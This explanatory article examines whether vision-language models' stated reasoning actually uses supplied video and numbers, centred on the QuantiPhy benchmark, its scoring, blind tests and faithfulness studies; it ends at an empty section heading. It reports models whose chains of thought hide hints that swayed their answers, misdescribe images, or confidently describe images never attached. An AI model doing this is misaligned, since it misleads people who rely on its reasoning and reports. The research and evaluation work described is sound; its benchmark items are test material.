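# Testing whether a model's stated reasoning uses the video or numbers it was given

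## What it means for reasoning to use the evidence supplied

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images or video together with text and replies in text. It learns many facts about the world in training, so it can often answer a question about a video either by working the answer out from the video or by relying on what similar things are usually like. Both methods may produce the same reply.

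Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, built a benchmark, that is, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, in which a model watches a short video and gives a physical quantity as a number. In one video a yellow car moves across the frame. The question supplies a single measurement, that the car is 5.67 m long, and asks for its width. On screen the length spans 135 pixels and the width 58, so the width is

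58/135 × 5.67 m ≈ 2.44 m,

which is close to the true value. But a model that never looked at the video could say "about 2 m", simply because cars are about that wide, and it would land within a fifth of the measured figure.

The supplied evidence is whatever the task gives the model to reason from, here the video and the stated length of 5.67 m. Li and colleagues call this supplied number the "prior". World knowledge, or parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training, such as the usual width of a car. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

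ChatGPT-5.1 produced the calculation above in its chain of thought. It picked out the frames near the two-second mark, ran image-processing tools to draw a box around the car, took the longer side of the box as the length, and did the division. Li and colleagues present this as a model case of using the evidence. They also report that they queried the model repeatedly and chose representative traces by hand, because on the same question some runs reasoned well and others ignored key inputs. The example therefore shows that such a model can use the evidence, but not how often it does.

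### From pixels to metres

The general task is called kinematic inference. Each question gives one size, speed or acceleration in real-world units and asks for another quantity, for either the same object or a different one. There are 3,355 such questions on 569 videos.

A video on its own fixes these quantities only in pixels. If X(t) is an object's position in the frame at time t, then its speed and acceleration in pixel units are approximately

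V(t) ≈ [X(t + dt) − X(t)] / dt

A(t) ≈ [X(t + 2dt) − 2X(t + dt) + X(t)] / dt²

where dt is the time between frames. The frame rate gives dt in seconds, so the one thing missing is how many metres a pixel stands for. This is the scale factor γ, and any one real measurement settles it:

γ = (real size) / (size in pixels), or (real speed) / (speed in pixels per second), or (real acceleration) / (acceleration in pixels per second squared).

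For the yellow car γ is 5.67/135, or 0.042 metres per pixel, and the same factor converts everything else in the scene. Had the car moved at 200 pixels per second, its speed would be 8.4 m/s. The calculation runs just as well from a speed to a size. One question in the benchmark supplies a walking speed of 1.25 m/s and asks for the height of a woman in yellow. Suppose the walker covers 100 pixels a second. Then γ is 0.0125, and a woman who stands 137 pixels tall is 1.71 m tall, which happens to be the annotated answer. (It is also, of course, an unremarkable guess at somebody's height.)

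A single γ works for a whole clip only under conditions that Li and colleagues impose on their videos. The camera stays still, and in the two-dimensional questions everything relevant moves in a plane parallel to the image. An object twice as far away spans half as many pixels, so the three-dimensional questions generally also include some distances from the camera.

Models need some world knowledge even when they use the evidence as intended. ChatGPT-5.1 had to recognise a car and treat the longer side of the box as its length. The task rules out only assumptions about how such objects normally move, requiring models to reason "strictly based on the prior conditions we provide". This rule would be odd outside a benchmark, where people are right to use what they know about cars, but it lets researchers tell which answers used the evidence.

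### Three links that can break

The supplied evidence, the chain of thought and the answer can depend on one another in several ways. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, represent the possibilities as causal graphs, with arrows between the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer. They take over four basic structures from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024). In a causal chain, which they regard as the ideal, the instruction shapes the reasoning and only the reasoning shapes the answer. In a common-cause structure the instruction drives both, and the reasoning is an explanation of an answer the model would have given anyway. Under full connection the instruction and the reasoning both act on the answer, and under isolation neither does. Put the supplied evidence in the place of the instruction, and there are three links to examine:

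- **Evidence to answer.** Different evidence would have led to a different answer, in the way the task requires.
- **Evidence to written reasoning.** What the chain of thought reports about the evidence comes from the evidence. The figures 135 and 58 came from the frames.
- **Written reasoning to answer.** The answer comes out of the written steps. If someone changed the 58 in the chain to 70, the model should answer 2.94 m.

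Input faithfulness is the link from evidence to answer. Chain faithfulness depends on the other two links and means that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The idea behind it is older than chains of thought. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns this into a practical test, in which a second model reads the chain and tries to predict what the first will answer when the input changes. Anyone who read the car calculation would predict that doubling the length doubles the width. If the model still answered 2.4 m, its chain would have misled the reader.

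The phrase "in the way the task requires" matters because a model can respond to the evidence and still use it badly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a model f equivariant under a change g to its input when the output undergoes a matching change g′, so that f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). The model is invariant when the output stays the same, so that f(g(x)) = f(x). The car question requires both: the width should rise to 4.87 m if the supplied length is raised to 11.34 m, but should not change if the background is replaced with a plain colour. A single answer cannot show whether a model meets either requirement, and Pres and colleagues object more broadly that researchers train and evaluate language models one input at a time.

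Each link can fail while the others hold, or nearly hold. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) illustrates the link from evidence to answer with an image of a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one. The model is asked the color of the boy's umbrella. It might inspect the woman's umbrella instead, correctly report that it is red, and answer "red". The report is true of the image and the answer follows from the report, but the image supports "blue". The model would also pass a crude sensitivity test, because changing the color of the woman's umbrella would change its answer.

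Only the link from evidence to written reasoning would fail if a model measured the yellow car's width, answered 2.44 m because of that measurement, and then wrote that it had recalled the width from a sales brochure. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear-cut real case. The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly named the colour of a purple polygon, but when given a hint in favour of red, it reported red, chose red, and did not mention the hint. Its answer agreed with its reasoning, but the reasoning misdescribed the picture, and that error carried over to the answer.

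To test whether GPT-4's answers depend on its written reasoning, Fu and colleagues replaced the written steps with random ones. On addition problems, accuracy barely changed, falling from 99.8% to 99.4%, so GPT-4 did not need its written steps to get from the numbers in the question to the answer. This does not establish whether the steps misdescribed what the model did, since a model could in principle add internally by the same method it writes down. On multiplication problems, the same replacement cut accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%.

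### What faithfulness is not

Input faithfulness is most easily confused with correctness. Li and colleagues print a shortened reply from MiniCPM-V 4.5, a small open model, to a question about a person's height. The question supplied the acceleration due to gravity, from which the model should have worked out the scale. The model answered "maybe the person's height is around 170cm", and the annotated height is exactly 170 cm. Judging from the shortened text, this seems to be a lucky guess. A model can also use the evidence and still give a wrong answer. If it misjudged the car's length as 120 pixels but did everything else properly, it would answer 2.74 m, which is worse than 2.44 m but still based on the evidence.

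Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people cannot see the process the explanation is meant to describe, and would not need the explanation if they could. By this argument, finding the chain of thought about the yellow car sensible does not show that it is faithful. A stronger check is to change the input and see how the answer responds. When Li and colleagues gave the same car an absurd length, the model stopped measuring.

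Accurate citation is easy to mistake for faithfulness. A chain of thought may quote the right length, cite the right frame and describe the object correctly, yet the answer may not be based on any of them. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often attend to the correct visual evidence but fail to use it in their reasoning. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) checks both whether each step matches what is visible and whether behaviour changes when the visual evidence changes, and treats neither check as sufficient alone.

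Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation always loses some information about the process it describes, so no method can meet a strict standard of faithfulness. They call for degrees of faithfulness instead. Input faithfulness also comes in degrees. A model may partly follow a supplied number, or use the video for speeds and world knowledge for sizes.

### Tests that plant a hint

Much of the best-known work on chains of thought tests whether a model admits to using something, not whether it used what it should have. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway a model without any mention in its chain of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025), as described in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7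 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the same kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Hase and Potts, who train models partly on such hints, state that they are "agnostic about what counts as good evidence". A model that wrote "I ignored the video and went by the size of a typical car" would be reporting honestly and would do well by the standard of a hint test, but it would be useless for measuring what the video shows.

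These rates need careful interpretation even for the question they were meant to answer. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A chain of thought that omits a hint may also be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* reports an experiment that sampled many chains of thought per question. The faithful share rose to nearly 0.9 for one small model when it had 16 attempts and the hint attributed an answer to a professor. Two other models stayed below 0.5, and the extra attempts made little difference when the hints were black squares or metadata.

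A model can also acknowledge hints more often while following them more often. Rahimiakbar and colleagues marked a wrong answer on 50 polygon images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had solved without help. The model chose the marked answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases did not mention the marks. When they added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times but failed to mention either hint in only 6 of those cases. Measuring acknowledgement alone would show a large improvement, even though the model now got the colour wrong in nearly every image. Three of the four models they tested on polygons likewise made more errors but fewer that left the hints unmentioned.

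## Why a good score does not show that the evidence was used

Li and colleagues grade each QuantiPhy answer only by mean relative accuracy (MRA), which gives partial credit according to how close the number is to the truth. A model that answers "about 2 m" for the width of the yellow car therefore scores well even if it answers without using the video.

### How mean relative accuracy works

For an answer ŷ and a true value y, the relative error is |ŷ − y| / |y|. The grader compares this error with ten tolerances and awards a tenth of a point for each tolerance that the error falls below. Li and colleagues write the rule as

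MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1( |ŷ − y| / |y| < 1 − θ )

where the sum runs over ten thresholds θ, and 1( ) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A higher θ leaves a smaller tolerance, 1 − θ.

In the main text, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and then 0.95, so the tolerances run from 90% down to 5%. Suppose the true width is 2.4 m and a model answers 1.6 m. The error is 0.8/2.4, or 33%, which is within six of the ten tolerances (90% to 40%), so the answer earns 0.6. In their appendix, however, Li and colleagues list the thresholds as 0.5, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95. The widest tolerance is then 50%, and the same answer earns 0.4. The guess of 2 m, against the annotated width of 2.43 m, earns 0.8 under the first set and 0.7 under the second.

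The published scores appear to use the main text's thresholds, although the project website repeats the appendix's. For example, the appendix lists a score of 0.7 for ChatGPT-5.1's estimate of a width as 1.8 m, which it gave without seeing the video. The estimate's error is 0.26, which earns 0.7 under the main text's thresholds but only 0.5 under the appendix's. Yu, Niu and He (2026), in *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning*, also use the main text's thresholds to score models on QuantiPhy. The rules that QuantiPhy (2026) published for a competition built on the benchmark use them too, and refer to this scoring as the original metric.

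The choice makes a large difference to what a guess is worth. Take a batch of objects whose true lengths spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10 cm to 10 m, and a model that answers 50 cm every time. A tolerance t accepts that answer for every true length between 0.5/(1 + t) and 0.5/(1 − t) metres, which is a share

ln[(1 + t)/(1 − t)] / ln 100

of the whole range. Averaging this share over the ten tolerances gives a score of 25% under the main text's thresholds and 13% under the appendix's. The model has looked at nothing, and the objects differ in length by a factor of up to a hundred. MRA is also kinder to low guesses than to high ones: half the true value earns 0.4 under the main text's thresholds, while double the true value earns nothing.

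Li and colleagues have good reasons for being lenient. Someone's height depends on whether hair and shoes count, and a cup's diameter on which side of the rim one measures from. Motion blur and low frame rates add unavoidable errors. Requiring exact matches would fail even ChatGPT-5.1's careful calculation of the car's width, 2.436 m against the annotated 2.43 m. It would also treat 3.1 m and 31 m as equally wrong for a car 3 m long. If relative errors were averaged directly, one wildly wrong answer could outweigh hundreds of good ones, whereas under MRA no answer can score below zero. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for measurement error in a blurred video is usually wide enough to accept a guess about a familiar object. A guess of 2 m earns at least 0.7 for any car between about 1.54 and 2.86 m wide, which covers practically every car on the road.

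### The leaderboard

Li and colleagues tested 21 models in late 2025. They divided the questions into four categories by whether the motion is two- or three-dimensional and whether the supplied number is a size ("static") or a speed or acceleration ("dynamic"). The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores.

| | Average | 2D static | 3D static | 2D dynamic | 3D dynamic |
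|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 55.6 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 53.1 | 46.3 | 51.5 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.0 | 35.8 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.8 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 29.1 |
| Fuyu-8B | 12.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 | 16.2 |

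The best model came within 2.5 points of the human participants, who judged 18 videos by eye and scored 55.6. Li and colleagues point out that a system that located the edges of objects to the pixel could recover the scale exactly and score far higher. Matching the human score would not show that a model used the video, because people can also rely on what they already know, such as how wide cars are.

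Small gaps on this table mean little, because scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In August 2026, Tan, Feng and colleagues tested eight models on QuantiPhy's public validation set of 159 questions (*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, 2026). They showed the models 16 frames of each video and told them to trust the supplied values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.2, more than twice its score in the table, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 29.5, lower than in the table. The highest score was 52.6, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two groups also treated missing answers differently. Li and colleagues asked up to five times and, according to their main text, averaged only over questions that got a usable number, though their appendix says failures count as zero. Tan and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it reached the length limit before the final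 answer.

### A car 5,670 metres long

One of the traces in Li and colleagues' paper shows how a poor method can produce a good score. They took the video of the yellow car, multiplied the supplied length by 1,000 to get 5,670 m, and asked ChatGPT-5.1 for the width again. They graded the answer against 2,430 m, the width of a car that long with the same proportions.

The displayed reasoning described the length as "unusually large", expressed doubt about whether it was "to scale", and continued with "Assuming a typical car's width-to-length ratio". The model then answered 2,268 m, which scored 0.9 because it was 6.7% below the rescaled true value.

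The figure 2,268 is exactly 0.4 × 5,670. A width-to-length ratio of 0.4 is a reasonable one to remember for cars, since it fits a car 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, but the boxes drawn on the video give 58/135, or about 0.43. The model seems to have taken the length from the question and the proportions from memory, though this is an inference because the displayed reasoning breaks off before any ratio appears.

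They go further in their commentary, describing the model as having abandoned both the video and the supplied number, and attributing the good score to its knowledge of cars. The arithmetic supports this for the video but not for the number. A model that had ignored the supplied 5,670 m would have answered something like 2 m, which scores zero against the true value of 2,430 m. The model's answer of 2,268 m would also have scored zero against the original true value of 2.43 m.

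On the project website, Li and colleagues describe the case in nearly the opposite way. They say the model does its arithmetic consistently, carries the absurd length through the calculation, and makes extreme errors because it doesn't check whether the result is plausible. This description fits the 2,268 m answer better, although an error of 6.7% is not extreme. It fits the companion question about speed even better, since the model answered 9,655 m/s when the rescaled correct answer was 5,070 m/s, and scored zero. But the criticism doesn't suit the task, because a model that carries 5,670 m through its calculation is following its instructions.

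The case shows less than the commentary suggests, but it does show that a remembered ratio can score almost as well as a measurement. On the original question, the remembered ratio gives 0.4 × 5.67 = 2.27 m, which again earns 0.9. The full measurement earned 1.0 only because it fell within the 5% tolerance, which a real measurement from a blurrier video could easily miss. Multiplying the supplied number does not expose the shortcut either, because the answer grows in proportion, as it should. Catching the shortcut would require changing the car's proportions in the video.

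### When guesses are often right

A benchmark score estimates how often, and how nearly, a model's answers are right. To see how little that fixes, suppose each answer comes either from measurement or from a guess based on world knowledge. Let p be the share of measured answers, m their average score, and g the average score of the guesses. The overall score is then

S = p·m + (1 − p)·g

Since m cannot exceed 1, the share of measured answers is at least (S − g)/(1 − g). Take ChatGPT-5.1's 53.1. If guesses earned nothing, the model must have measured in at least 53% of cases. If guesses earned 0.4 on average, 22% would be enough. (Real answers can mix the two, as the 5,670 m car shows, so even this is too tidy.)

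The score is therefore good evidence that the model measured the answer when g is close to zero, meaning that nobody could guess the answer from the question. The yellow car's speed at the two-second mark is harder to guess than its width. The car was moving at 5.07 m/s, but it could as easily have been crawling or doing 30 m/s, and a guess of 12 m/s scores zero. A benchmark can also make guesses less likely to succeed by using unusual scenes. But for ordinary objects g has to be measured, most directly by hiding the video and asking again.

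A model can score well on questions about the sizes of objects without seeing them. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) collected 331 questions about the dimensions of objects in photographs of cluttered everyday scenes and measured every object with a tape. ChatGPT 5.5, which received the questions without the photographs, came within 10% of the true size on 36.9% of them. A person who looked at the photographs scored 39.3%, and the best of 12 open-weight vision-language models, also with the photographs, scored 30.8%. On a larger set of more than 10,000 questions about nine kinds of object, such as shoes, cups and laptops, the two largest Qwen models did beat the text-only answers, the better of them by 43.6% to 32.4%. But that set has only 27 question templates, one for each dimension of each kind of object, so a list of 27 typical sizes would supply an answer to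 every question.

Unlike QuantiPhy's questions, these supply no reference measurement, so relying on typical sizes is legitimate. The result still bears on QuantiPhy because it measures how useful such knowledge is. Meivar and colleagues add that errors are as hard to interpret as successes, because a wrong size does not show whether the model misidentified the object or misjudged its surroundings. Puyin Li, co-first author of the QuantiPhy paper, called vision-language models "very successful guessers" in Stanford HAI's *AI Can’t Do Physics Well* (2026).

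Models with higher scores do not always use the evidence more. Tan and colleagues measured each model's MRA and how much its answers changed when all the supplied quantities were multiplied by the same factor. A response slope of 1 means that the answer scaled fully with the quantities, and 0 means that it did not change. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-lowest MRA of the eight models, 29.5, but the highest slope, 0.94. GLM-4.6V had an MRA of 45.4 but the lowest slope, 0.69. A plausible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash used the number it was given but measured badly, while GLM-4.6V more often relied on typical magnitudes that happened to be right. Score and slope were only loosely related, not inversely, since the top scorer also had a high slope, 0.90.

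The same team found a starker case when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on exact answers to questions about simulated videos. Every question included the true measurement. On a type of scene that was not in the training, the model's MRA rose from 27.7 to 37.1 while its slope fell from 0.66 to 0.18, so its answers became more accurate but followed the supplied measurement less closely. Tan and colleagues suggest that exact answers also teach a model the usual magnitudes in the training videos, for example that stopping distances are about half a metre. They report both figures because a model could follow the supplied number perfectly and still be wrong by the same factor every time.

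An average score also doesn't show which individual answers to trust. Asking the same question several times and keeping the answers that agree does little to filter out wrong answers based on memory, because a model that relies on a remembered car width will give much the same answer each time. Yu and colleagues tried this on 20 models. Keeping the half of the answers with the best agreement rejected only 1.3% of those that were stable but wrong. Their own method, which combines agreement with tests such as removing the video and changing the supplied number, rejected 40.9%.

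That method is also flawed, at least for QuantiPhy, because it favours answers that stay the same when the supplied number changes, although a correct answer should change in proportion. Among answers that did track the number, the method rejected 95.8% of the wrong ones but kept only 11.1% of the correct ones, roughly as one would expect from this flaw.

### A competition ranked by accuracy

NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, included a QuantiPhy Challenge among its competitions. The challenge's organisers say on its website that the harder question behind the benchmark is whether predictions are "faithful to what the model actually sees". But both the main track, which is open to any model, and the second track, which admits only systems built on publicly available weights and tools, rank entries by MRA alone, averaged over the four categories.

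Teams submit one number for each test question, without any reasoning. The server scores only these answers to the original questions, so the ranking does not show whether a width was measured or remembered. Entrants even have an incentive to blend the two, because pulling a noisy measurement towards the usual value for that kind of object will often reduce the error and raise the score. Statisticians would consider this sensible estimation, and the published rules do not penalise it.

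The organisers have announced the top three teams in each track, who are due to present their methods at the NeurIPS workshop in Sydney on 11 and 12 December 2026. The rules require those teams to publish a package that lets others reproduce their results. Anyone could then change the supplied numbers or videos and see whether the winning systems' answers change as they should.

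## Removing the video and asking again

A blind test asks a model the same question twice, once with the video and once without, and compares the two scores. The score without the video estimates what a guess earns on average, which is g in the last section. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a blind score on multiple-choice questions is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds chance. QuantiPhy's questions require a numerical answer and have no fixed chance score, though its lenient scoring gives some credit even to a model that always returns the same number.

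### QuantiPhy without its videos

Li and colleagues ran the test on 161 two-dimensional questions. They removed the video and kept the rest of the prompt, including the supplied number, so a blind model could still reason from a stated length of 5.67 m to a likely width. Thirteen of the 21 models have a score in both conditions, among them the six proprietary models and the best open-weight one:

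| | With video | Without video | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | −14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 36.1 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | −12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | +16.6 |

The first four models in this table lost between a quarter and a third of their scores. Those losses are too large to call modest, although Li and colleagues report "only modest differences" for most models and name these four as strong systems for which this holds. ChatGPT-5.1 lost 17.1 points, which is more than the gap between it and Qwen3-VL-8B on the full leaderboard. Grok 4.1's drop was modest. With 161 questions, each score has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so Grok's drop could be noise, but ChatGPT-5.1's almost certainly is not.

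Their broader point, that guessing scores many points on this benchmark, is well supported. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 16 of the 21 models that had it.

GPT-5 scored much higher without the video, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. The frames may have confused it. But it scored 53.7 with the video when they led it through the calculation in four steps, so its score of 34.2 when asked directly may be due more to how it handled the direct question, or to failed replies, than to the footage.

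Using the blind score as g in the formula from the last section, ChatGPT-5.1's share of measured answers is at least (0.561 − 0.390)/(1 − 0.390), or 28%, and Grok 4.1's is at least 6%. This assumes that a guess earns the same score with or without the video. The two scores set no upper limit, because ChatGPT-5.1 may have measured every time but often badly.

### The yellow car, unseen

One trace in the paper comes from a blind run on the yellow car. ChatGPT-5.1 still had the car's length from the prompt, and had to give its width and its speed at the two-second mark. Its speed estimate of 12 m/s was more than twice the true figure and scored zero. Its width estimate of 1.8 m scored 0.7.

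An ordinary car is about 1.8 m wide. The model's answer does not seem to be based on the supplied length, since the width-to-length ratio of 0.4 that it apparently used in the 5,670 m case would have given 2.27 m. Li and colleagues say on their project website that such guesses often miss by a wide margin, as the speed guess did here. In the paper they stress the width, and suggest that much of the model's size estimation may come from world knowledge even when it has the video.

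That last step does not follow from the blind run. With the video, the same model did measure the width in at least one run, and it could have done so even if it was also able to guess the width. Blind success shows that a question can be answered without the evidence, but not that the model ignored the evidence when it had it. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks inside models for signs that an answer did not depend on the image, has the same problem, because when the image is present, the output alone is not enough to identify such answers. It therefore labels answers by comparing each model's responses with and without the image, and treats the label as a proxy.

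A small gap between the two scores can also have different causes. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a set of 2,023 questions about videos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.7% from the text alone and gained nothing from the frames. Because the text was enough to answer most of the questions, the model could have used the frames or ignored them and scored about the same. On MMSI-Video-Bench, one of the benchmarks that *Video-Index* (2026) audited, accuracy was 28.7% without the video and 28.3% with 32 frames. In this case, the frames were more likely no use to the model, since it did badly with and without them.

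### Correcting for chance

The best-known results from testing models without the visual input cover still images as well as video. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six benchmarks, of which two use video and three are medical. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60 and 99% on individual benchmarks.

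This ratio gives the blind model credit for luck. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without, on questions with four options. The raw ratio is 60/80, or 75%. But random picking would earn 25% in either condition, and what matters is how much of the advantage over random picking survives:

(blind − chance) / (full − chance) = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) ≈ 64%

The correction matters more when the blind score is low. A model that could only guess without the image would score 25% and appear to keep 31% of its accuracy, but the corrected figure is zero.

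Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 (which Li and colleagues call ChatGPT-5.1) correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without seeing any images. Its accuracy was 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a test of reading micrographs.

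Newer results on video are lower. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model from July 2026, on six video benchmarks. Without the video, it kept 51% of its accuracy on average, or 29% after the correction. With the video, it scored nearly the same on EgoSchema (80.6%) and Perception Test (82.6%). Without it, the model kept about 45% of its advantage over chance on EgoSchema but only 12% on Perception Test. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) likewise found, across twenty video models, that accuracy is not a reliable sign of how much a model depends on the video.

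Simple rules can produce some of this blind advantage. Piercy and colleagues tried rules such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points, although picking the best rule after seeing the results inflates this margin.

A model trained to answer without the images can find far more clues in the text. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. Training had exposed it to patterns in the benchmark's wording and answers, which the radiologists presumably had not studied. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor measure of the ability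 to read X-rays, but it does not show what the other models did with the X-rays they were given.

Blind scores also depend on how the replies are graded. When Piercy and colleagues scored one blind run on QBench-Video with the benchmark's own software, Gemini 3.6 Flash got 17.3%, far below the 37.3% expected from chance. The software rejected letters in parentheses, which appeared in 562 of the 868 replies. More tolerant grading of the same replies gave 50.8%.

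### Omitted, blacked out or announced

A tester can leave out the video or replace it with black frames or unrelated footage. The tester can also choose whether to tell the model about the change.

Leaving the video out and blacking it out have similar effects on accuracy. Piercy and colleagues found the two within 4.1 points of each other on every benchmark. But the choice greatly affects how often a model declines to answer. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on open-ended questions about short clips. On questions that could not be answered from the clip, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of the time with the clip and 5.2% of the time without it, although the prompt asked for an answer based only on the video. Given a blank clip, on a different set of questions, it declined 73.0% of the time. Gemini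 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can detect that a blank clip is unusual but has nothing to inspect when the clip is missing.

Many models will describe a missing image if nobody tells them it is missing. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage, and distinguish it from more familiar hallucinations, in which a model gets details wrong in an image it does have. To measure it, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images they never attached. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Without any image, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue in a histology slide, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. A stock instruction to base statements on the visual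 evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models.

These rates are probably somewhat too high. The judge, a language model, checked only whether a reply mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt, and counted everything else as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this kind with human labels and found that people agreed with only 48% of the mirages the judge reported. That test included wrong images as well as blank ones, and such a judge handles wrong images badly, so the judge's error rate on Phantom-0 may well be lower.

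Ahmed and colleagues also show that the wording of the prompt matters. Across blank and wrong images, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages 45% of the time, and 90% of the time when it was told to answer directly. QuantiPhy uses a similar prompt, which tells the model to give only a number and a unit, and Li and colleagues asked again when a reply contained no number. Their blind scores therefore can't be used to tell whether a model noticed that the video was gone. The same is true of most of the benchmark prompts in *Mirage*, which require the model to select one of the options. When a model has to answer, a high blind score shows that the questions can often be answered without the visual input, and isn't evidence that the model was pretending to see.

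Telling the model that the image is missing also changes its accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-5.1's instructions saying that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions in 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the added sentence in 23 subjects and worse in 5. They infer that a model which behaves as though it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it has been told to guess, though they acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. A simpler explanation is that a model puts less work into an answer when it is told to guess.

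A test that tells the model the video has been removed may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the video. This applies to *Video-Index*, whose prompt says that the video is missing and asks for a guess. Even so, *Video-Index* reports 56.7% accuracy without the video on Video-MME, a widely used benchmark with four options per question, and 70.2% with 32 frames. After subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing, the score without the video is 70% of the score with 32 frames. Giving the model a single frame did not improve on its score without the video.

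### Keeping the questions that models cannot guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It runs every model in a comparison without the images, deletes each question that at least one of them got right, and then compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. They applied it to three benchmarks with three models, and it deleted about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

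They warn that the new scores are only relative, because the set of remaining questions depends on which models took part. Scores on those questions from models that did not take part are not comparable, and some guessable questions may remain.

The method also deletes good questions by chance. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time, so B-Clean would throw away about half of a benchmark that contained no clues. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the remaining questions is also below the 20% expected from random guessing, which is odd if the score measures what the model can see. The selection may be responsible, because GPT-5.1 got every remaining question wrong without the image, so whenever it gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. The low score may mean that the images seldom changed its answer, or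 that the remaining questions are the hardest ones.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar selection but got a very different result. Their questions are not multiple-choice, so models are less likely to guess correctly. The ten models answered 83.4 to 97.7% of the answerable questions correctly with the video and 23.8 to 42.2% without it. For 178 of these questions, no model was right without the video, but the models scored 75.3 to 97.2% on them with it. Guessing cannot explain those scores, so the models must have used the video.

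The same selection on QuantiPhy would keep the question about the yellow car's speed and drop the one about its width. A correct speed would then be good evidence that the model had watched the car move. It would be weaker evidence that the model had used the stated length of 5.67 m, because a blind test removes the video but leaves that number in place. A model could watch the car, assume a typical car length, and still get close to the right speed.

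## Changing the supplied number and watching the answer

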